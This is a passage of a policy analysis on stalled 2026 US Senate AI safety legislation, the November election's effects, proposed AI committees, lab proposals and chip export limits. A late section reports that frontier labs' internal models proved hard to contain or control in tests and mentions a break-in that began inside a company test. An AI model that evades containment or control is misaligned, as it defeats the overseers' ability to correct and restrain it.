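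The testing dispute looks easier to settle. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill requires companies to take part in federal tests but not to pass them. A similar clause would have given Democrats compulsory testing without Thune having to grant officials a new power to write rules or stop releases. Such a law would be weaker than what Cantwell wanted, but it would produce evidence about dangerous models that a voluntary system might miss. There is no public evidence that the negotiators considered it.

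Thune did not list preemption as a main sticking point, although Rozen's sources said the draft would stop states from enforcing some of their own laws. The negotiators may have settled the issue, or Thune may have seen it as secondary. It was not settled for Cantwell, who opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

#### Cantwell's absence

Cantwell had given feedback in the past, but Roll Call reported that she was not part of the negotiations in mid-September. The draft could have passed without her if all the Republicans, Klobuchar and six other Democrats had voted for it. But Democrats who don't follow AI closely would look to her for guidance as the senior Democrat on the committee, and her opposition would have given them an easy reason to vote no.

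Leaving Cantwell out may have made the early talks simpler, since three people can agree on a text more easily than four. But it caused problems later, when Klobuchar had to look for co-sponsors and Cantwell's demands became demands to change a bill the others had already negotiated. The evidence that Cantwell mattered is good, because Thune named her both as a senator whose support Klobuchar wanted and as the source of one of the two main disputes.

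#### The companies, Trump and the election

Anthropic's objections may have delayed the bill, but they do not explain the September standstill on their own. If Newsquawk's item dates from July, the talks had recovered by September, and if it dates from October, the standstill came first. The objections could still have mattered throughout, especially as Amodei could contact Thune directly. But OpenAI supported the talks, so the industry was divided.

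Trump's opposition probably mattered more than the negotiators said. Republican senators had little to gain from a difficult vote on a bill that the president might veto. In July, Duball expected Cruz to wait for the administration's approval before bringing Blackburn's package to the committee, and Cruz may have been as cautious about the Senate draft. But Thune kept working on his bill after Trump's "hoax" posts and told Kight that "the threats are real". Neither he nor Cruz blamed the president when explaining the standstill, though Republican leaders would have been unlikely to do so publicly.

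Democrats had their own reason to wait, since they expected to gain seats in November. Whether waiting made sense depends on what they thought they could pass afterward. Suppose a Democratic senator thought a bill with mandatory testing was worth twice as much as the Senate draft, and that passing the draft would rule out the stronger bill for years. Blocking the draft would be the better choice only if the stronger bill had a better than even chance of becoming law later. The draft's chances don't affect this calculation, because if it failed, the senator could still try for the stronger bill.

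With Trump in office until January 2029, better than even odds were unlikely. But holding out can also improve the bill under negotiation, and Cantwell may have been trying to do that. Klobuchar publicly wanted to act at once, so the case for holding out is more likely to explain the shortage of Democratic co-sponsors than her own conduct.

The dispute over testing and the Commerce Department's powers is the best-supported explanation for the standstill, because Thune described it in detail and Cantwell's public statements match his account. Because of the election and the calendar, neither side then risked much by leaving the dispute unresolved. Trump's opposition may have been just as important, but the evidence that it affected the talks is circumstantial.

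### October to December

In October attention shifted to other proposals. Cantwell published her own framework on the 7th. Ten days later a draft bill by Anthropic leaked to the press, and the company, "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab", was on the defensive, according to *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026).

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices after policymakers asked what its proposals would look like as a bill. He said it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, and that offering this text as late as September suggested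 Anthropic would settle for an unacceptable compromise.

Cimino did not name the offices, so it is unclear whether Klobuchar, Cruz or Thune received the text. The leak came after the draft stalled, so it cannot have been the cause. But it probably made the draft harder to revive, because Democrats who wanted strict rules could no longer assume that a bill Anthropic supported would satisfy safety advocates.

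After the November election, Senate Democrats focused on the next Congress. On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI and that the next majority leader should have a "day-one plan" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). The letter does not mention the Senate draft or the lame-duck session. The next day, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) described Democrats as debating how to establish guardrails in the next Congress.

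As of December 6 there was no public sign that Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune had introduced the Senate draft, that the Commerce Committee had marked it up, or that leaders had attached it to the defense bill. The Senate could still have passed a contested bill by about December 16 if Thune had started the cloture process on Monday, December 7. That would have left the House four weekdays to pass identical text and send it to Trump by December 22. Meeting that schedule would have required the senators to settle their disagreements over a weekend and Johnson to give up his opposition within two weeks.

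## What the November election changed

The Senate draft, which the outgoing Congress was supposed to pass, was still unfinished when Democrats won both chambers on November 3. From January 2027 they will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, against 44 and at least 173 for the Republicans. ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) reported the House figures on November 24, when three races were still undecided, two of them headed for a December runoff in Louisiana. Democrats had by then gained 45 House seats, their best result in that chamber since 1990.

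### Whether voters asked for AI rules

More than half of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) concluded that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy".

That reads a lot into one question. Lau and her co-authors say the question was about AI and data centers, as do Hickok and Rotenberg in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says it was about AI data centers, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) uses the same description when reporting a similar result from its own exit polls. The difference matters because, if the question was about the narrower subject, someone angry about electricity bills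 would count toward the majority without having any opinion on whether an AI model might help someone grow a virus.

Few voters named AI when pollsters asked for their single top issue. In an NBC poll from October, 3 percent chose AI data centers. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found after the election that AI had driven 1 percent of votes. These results are compatible with polls that asked about major factors, because a voter can call several issues major factors but can put only one of them first.

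Local results were much more lopsided. Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 ballot contests, and Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, quoted by Mills, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. But these contests were about buildings, power and water, not how companies train or test models.

Buchanan's firm also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. Respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Members of Congress could reasonably conclude that tougher rules would be popular, though none of these polls showed whether voters preferred a testing program, a right to sue or a ban.

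### The votes Democrats still need

In the old Senate, a united Republican majority needed seven Democrats to end debate. The new Democratic majority will need four Republicans. The numbers in the table are for votes in which every member takes part.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats will have | Votes still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a bill in the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| Cloture in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
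| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | 28 to 31 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

House leaders could lose 41 Democrats and still pass a bill without Republican votes. Senate leaders have much less room for defections, because they need one more Republican for every Democrat who votes no.

Four Republicans with seats in the next Senate, Thune, Cruz, Hawley and Kennedy, had each backed some kind of AI safety bill. Four Republican votes might be just enough to pass a bill, but these senators had backed three different ones, and Thune and Cruz had resisted the powers that Democrats most wanted to add to theirs. Getting four Republicans to agree on one bill would be harder than finding four who want some kind of law.

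Overriding a veto is far harder, because it would take the votes of a quarter of Republican senators and about one in six House Republicans. Trump might prefer to sign a bill with that much Republican support.

Some Democrats wanted to change the Senate's procedures. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland ran against Schumer for the party's leadership after the election. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) quotes his complaint that "The Senate moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. He wanted to keep bills opposed by powerful companies from stalling indefinitely. Yet even if Democrats abolished the 60-vote rule, Trump could veto what they passed, and they would again have to find 11 Republicans.

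### Who had a reason to settle before January

The lame-duck session is the last chance for Republicans who want a law to write it themselves. Cruz runs the Commerce Committee and Thune controls the floor until January 3. After that, Republicans cannot bring a bill to the floor, though they can still block one with 41 of their 44 votes against cloture or with Trump's veto.

The power to stop bills is enough for Republicans who oppose any regulation, but not for those who want to override state laws. That takes a new federal statute, and Democrats will decide whether one gets a vote. State governments were also becoming less friendly to the companies. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won full control of government in six more states. The same paper suggests that states may move faster than Congress. Developers that already disliked three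 state laws on frontier models therefore had good reason to want a deal in December.

Democrats had less reason to hurry, but the case for waiting was weaker than the size of their victory suggests. For a Democratic senator who thought a bill with mandatory testing was worth twice as much as the Senate draft, waiting made sense only if that bill had a better than even chance of passing later.

Suppose that before the election the senator gave the stronger bill a 30 percent chance of passing Congress, and a 40 percent chance that Trump would then sign it. Its overall chance of becoming law was 12 percent. If the election raised the chance of passage to 80 percent and left the chance of Trump signing unchanged, the overall chance is now 32 percent, which is still too low to justify waiting. For that, the senator would have to think Trump about 63 percent likely to sign. These numbers are invented,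 but the election did change only the chance of passage, since Trump was not on the ballot.

Senators also care about who gets the credit. Cruz and Thune would share it if a law passed in December, while the new majority would get most of it if one passed in the spring. Until December 1, two candidates for leader were also competing for the votes of Democratic senators. Some of those senators wanted promises of strong action on AI, so it was a poor time to ask them to accept a compromise with Cruz.

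In the most natural bargain, Republicans would have accepted mandatory testing and Democrats would have accepted a narrow limit on state laws. As of December 6, there was no public sign that either party had offered this.

### The proposal for a select committee

Once Republicans were about to lose control of the agenda, Congress increasingly argued over who should write the rules. Trump still opposed strong regulation, though he had begun to say that someone must manage AI's dangers. But he would not be the one to decide which committee handled the bills.

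Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested a Select Committee on AI, a panel devoted to that subject, in a November 19 letter to Schumer and Van Hollen that his office published. He wanted the committee to have the "power and resources" to help the Senate keep pace with the technology. The idea predated the election; on September 29, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026).

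Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona had also asked for such a panel before the election. His office listed its subjects as national security, jobs, children, consumers, privacy, civil rights, elections, critical infrastructure and energy. A panel that covered all of these would overlap with many of the Senate's existing committees.

Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers. According to Newsweek, so did Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, whose model was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, formed in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills to the floor of each chamber. Without that power, a new AI committee could hold hearings and publish reports, but the Commerce Committee would still decide which bills received a markup. Hickenlooper wrote that his committee would "complement" the existing ones but did not say whether it would write bills.

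Some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel in their chamber to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. They still have a reasonable case. An existing committee has staff and could mark up a bill early in the year, while a new one would still be choosing its members. Senate opponents could also filibuster the resolution creating a new committee, and the resolution might then need 60 votes, like any contested bill.

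The best reply is that the existing committees had years to produce a law on frontier models and did not. A select committee would at least give senators who wanted to work on AI a place to do so full time. If speed is the main worry, the Senate could let the Commerce Committee take up the most urgent rules in January and ask a new panel to study slower problems such as jobs.

Hickok and Rotenberg, who work for an AI policy research group, were more worried about secrecy. In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, had conducted much of the Senate's work on AI in off-the-record meetings. Hickok and Rotenberg had objected at the time and now called it a "consequential mistake". The same complaint applies to the unpublished Senate draft, though private talks can also help senators compromise.

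Democratic senators re-elected Schumer as their leader on December 1. He had not said whether he supported a joint committee. Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select panel in the House.

### The new chairs and what they can do without a law

The majority's senior member on a committee normally becomes its chair, so Cantwell is likely to take over the Commerce Committee from Cruz. Her October framework, which is built on federal testing, could then become the text that others try to amend. In the fall, it was little more than a list of objections to a bill that three other senators were writing.

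Van Hollen's program was close to hers on testing. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reported that he wanted to require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create. He lost the leadership contest, but none of his opponents had campaigned on leaving the companies alone. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (Associated Press, December 4, 2026) reported that the party believed the rapid growth of AI demanded action.

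The new chairs will also be able to open investigations, which require neither 60 votes nor Trump's approval. Lau and colleagues describe promised inquiries into AI companies, chips, data centers, surveillance and the industry's ties to the White House. On election night, Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked that somebody would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas.

An investigation could settle some questions that the companies had been able to avoid, such as Representative Pat Ryan's unanswered question to OpenAI about other incidents. A company can ignore a letter from a minority member much more easily than a subpoena. Hearings cannot force a developer to change a model, but they could give Congress better evidence of what a law should cover.

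AI legislation will have to compete for time with the Democrats' other priorities. According to ABC News, the first votes in their 100-day agenda would reverse cuts to Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and restore tax credits for health insurance. Tom Suozzi, a centrist Democrat from New York, wanted House Democrats to spend three quarters of their time on the cost of living and the rest on holding the administration to account. A bill on data centers and electricity prices fits that plan more easily than one on catastrophic risk.

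Supporters of safety legislation were trying to keep it from becoming a purely Democratic project. Two House Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, joined Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the kill switch bill, to start a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Whitesides told Newsweek that there were options besides doing nothing and banning AI. A caucus has no power over bills, but it could help identify Republicans willing to vote for safety legislation.

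### Two House plans that keep stricter state laws

In July, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act proposed uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). After the election, Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democrat, proposed a revised plan that would let states keep stricter laws.

Beyer and another Democrat, Sara Jacobs of California, took the same position in an outline they wrote with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Jacobs's office announced the outline on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

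Both plans would make federal law a floor that states could exceed. Trahan had accepted limits on state law in return for the support of Jay Obernolte and other Republicans, whom she needed to have any hope of a vote in the old House. In the new House, her own party will decide which bills get a vote. But a bill will still need four Republican votes in the Senate, and the president has demanded a single federal standard. Democrats may therefore have to restore some preemption before one becomes law. Maloy's name on the outline is slight evidence that not every Republican will insist on preemption.

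### New warnings from the laboratories

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Both companies had internal models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and had found the internal models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

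"Many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff, and outsiders cannot inspect the models. Still, Hubinger and Marks had expressed similar fears under their own names in September, and neither company dismissed the subject when replying to Axios. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic pointed out that this would not make a model safe. The Hugging Face break-in supports that view, since it began inside a company's own test. Keeping models internal also creates a problem for legislators, because a law that only lets the government block releases may not cover those models.

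Six days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The labs would raise the limits over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web.

Any such limit needs a measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely next words, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little computing to calculate and, unlike the amount of computing used in training, reflects something the model can do.

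But Congress was frightened by models' ability to hack, not their ability to predict text. A developer can train a model to hack better by rewarding successful attacks, which need not improve its predictions of ordinary writing. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made a similar objection on December 4, arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, but he offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. If the two companies cannot agree on a measure, Congress would do better to let an agency choose several tests and replace them as they fail than to put one in a statute.

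The proposal also has the same weakness as the White House accord, since each company would have to trust its rivals to stop. Altman and Brockman went further than the accord in one respect, by accepting that a lab might have to hold back a more capable model until it could prove the safeguards were ready.

### A pause, or a ban on self-improvement

In early December Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He again called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, the two main parts of the bill he and Greg Casar had announced in September. In remarks quoted by Newsweek, he told CNN that he thought his colleagues were "beginning to wake up" but was not sure they would do so fast enough.

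In November Casar also called for something narrower, a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He said it would be a priority in the next Congress, according to a Reason article on the September bill. Hickenlooper's letter asked Senate leaders to "consider" the same ban. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reported that three days before writing the letter, he had outlined a position in which the United States would race China but regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes. He said AI might not need "unlimited" self-improvement. A senator who was not asking the industry to stop was therefore open to limiting automated AI research.

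The narrower ban avoids one fault of the Sanders and Casar bill, whose definition of superintelligence might cover products already on sale, but its own scope is hard to define. Frontier models were already writing their developers' internal code, the Associated Press noted. A law against any AI help with AI research would therefore shut down ordinary work at every leading lab. If the law banned only research without human direction, a company might comply by having an engineer approve a few hundred steps a day with little scrutiny. Hickenlooper's letter rightly focused on systems that advance "autonomously" beyond human control, but legislators would have to say how much human review is enough and how an inspector could check it.

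Amodei was open to a verifiable pause if it was "truly global" and included China, which he thought unlikely. Otherwise he wanted democracies to slow their own development under strong regulation, and to slow China enough that they could do so without falling behind. That would mean tighter controls on chips, better security at the labs and a crackdown on distillation, which is copying a model by training another on its answers.

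### Chip limits in the defense bill

Chip controls were the part of this program most likely to pass in December. In late October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. According to Lau and colleagues, members of both parties criticized how the administration had policed chip sales to China, and they pushed for stricter export controls in the annual defense bill.

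On November 19, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as companies tied to China's military. No buyer had received any of the chips by May, and Nvidia said it later stopped sending its H200 chip to China, so the records are better evidence of what the department was willing to allow than of what China received.

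Trump might resist the limits. His administration had agreed to the H200 sales, and he had personally lobbied Nvidia's board to bring Huang back after Huang resigned. But vetoing the defense bill would be risky for him. Congress overrode his veto of one in January 2021, the only override of his first term.

Chip limits have support from both parties because they restrict sales to China and put no safety duty on American developers. A member of Congress can vote for the limits and still believe that OpenAI and Anthropic should regulate themselves.
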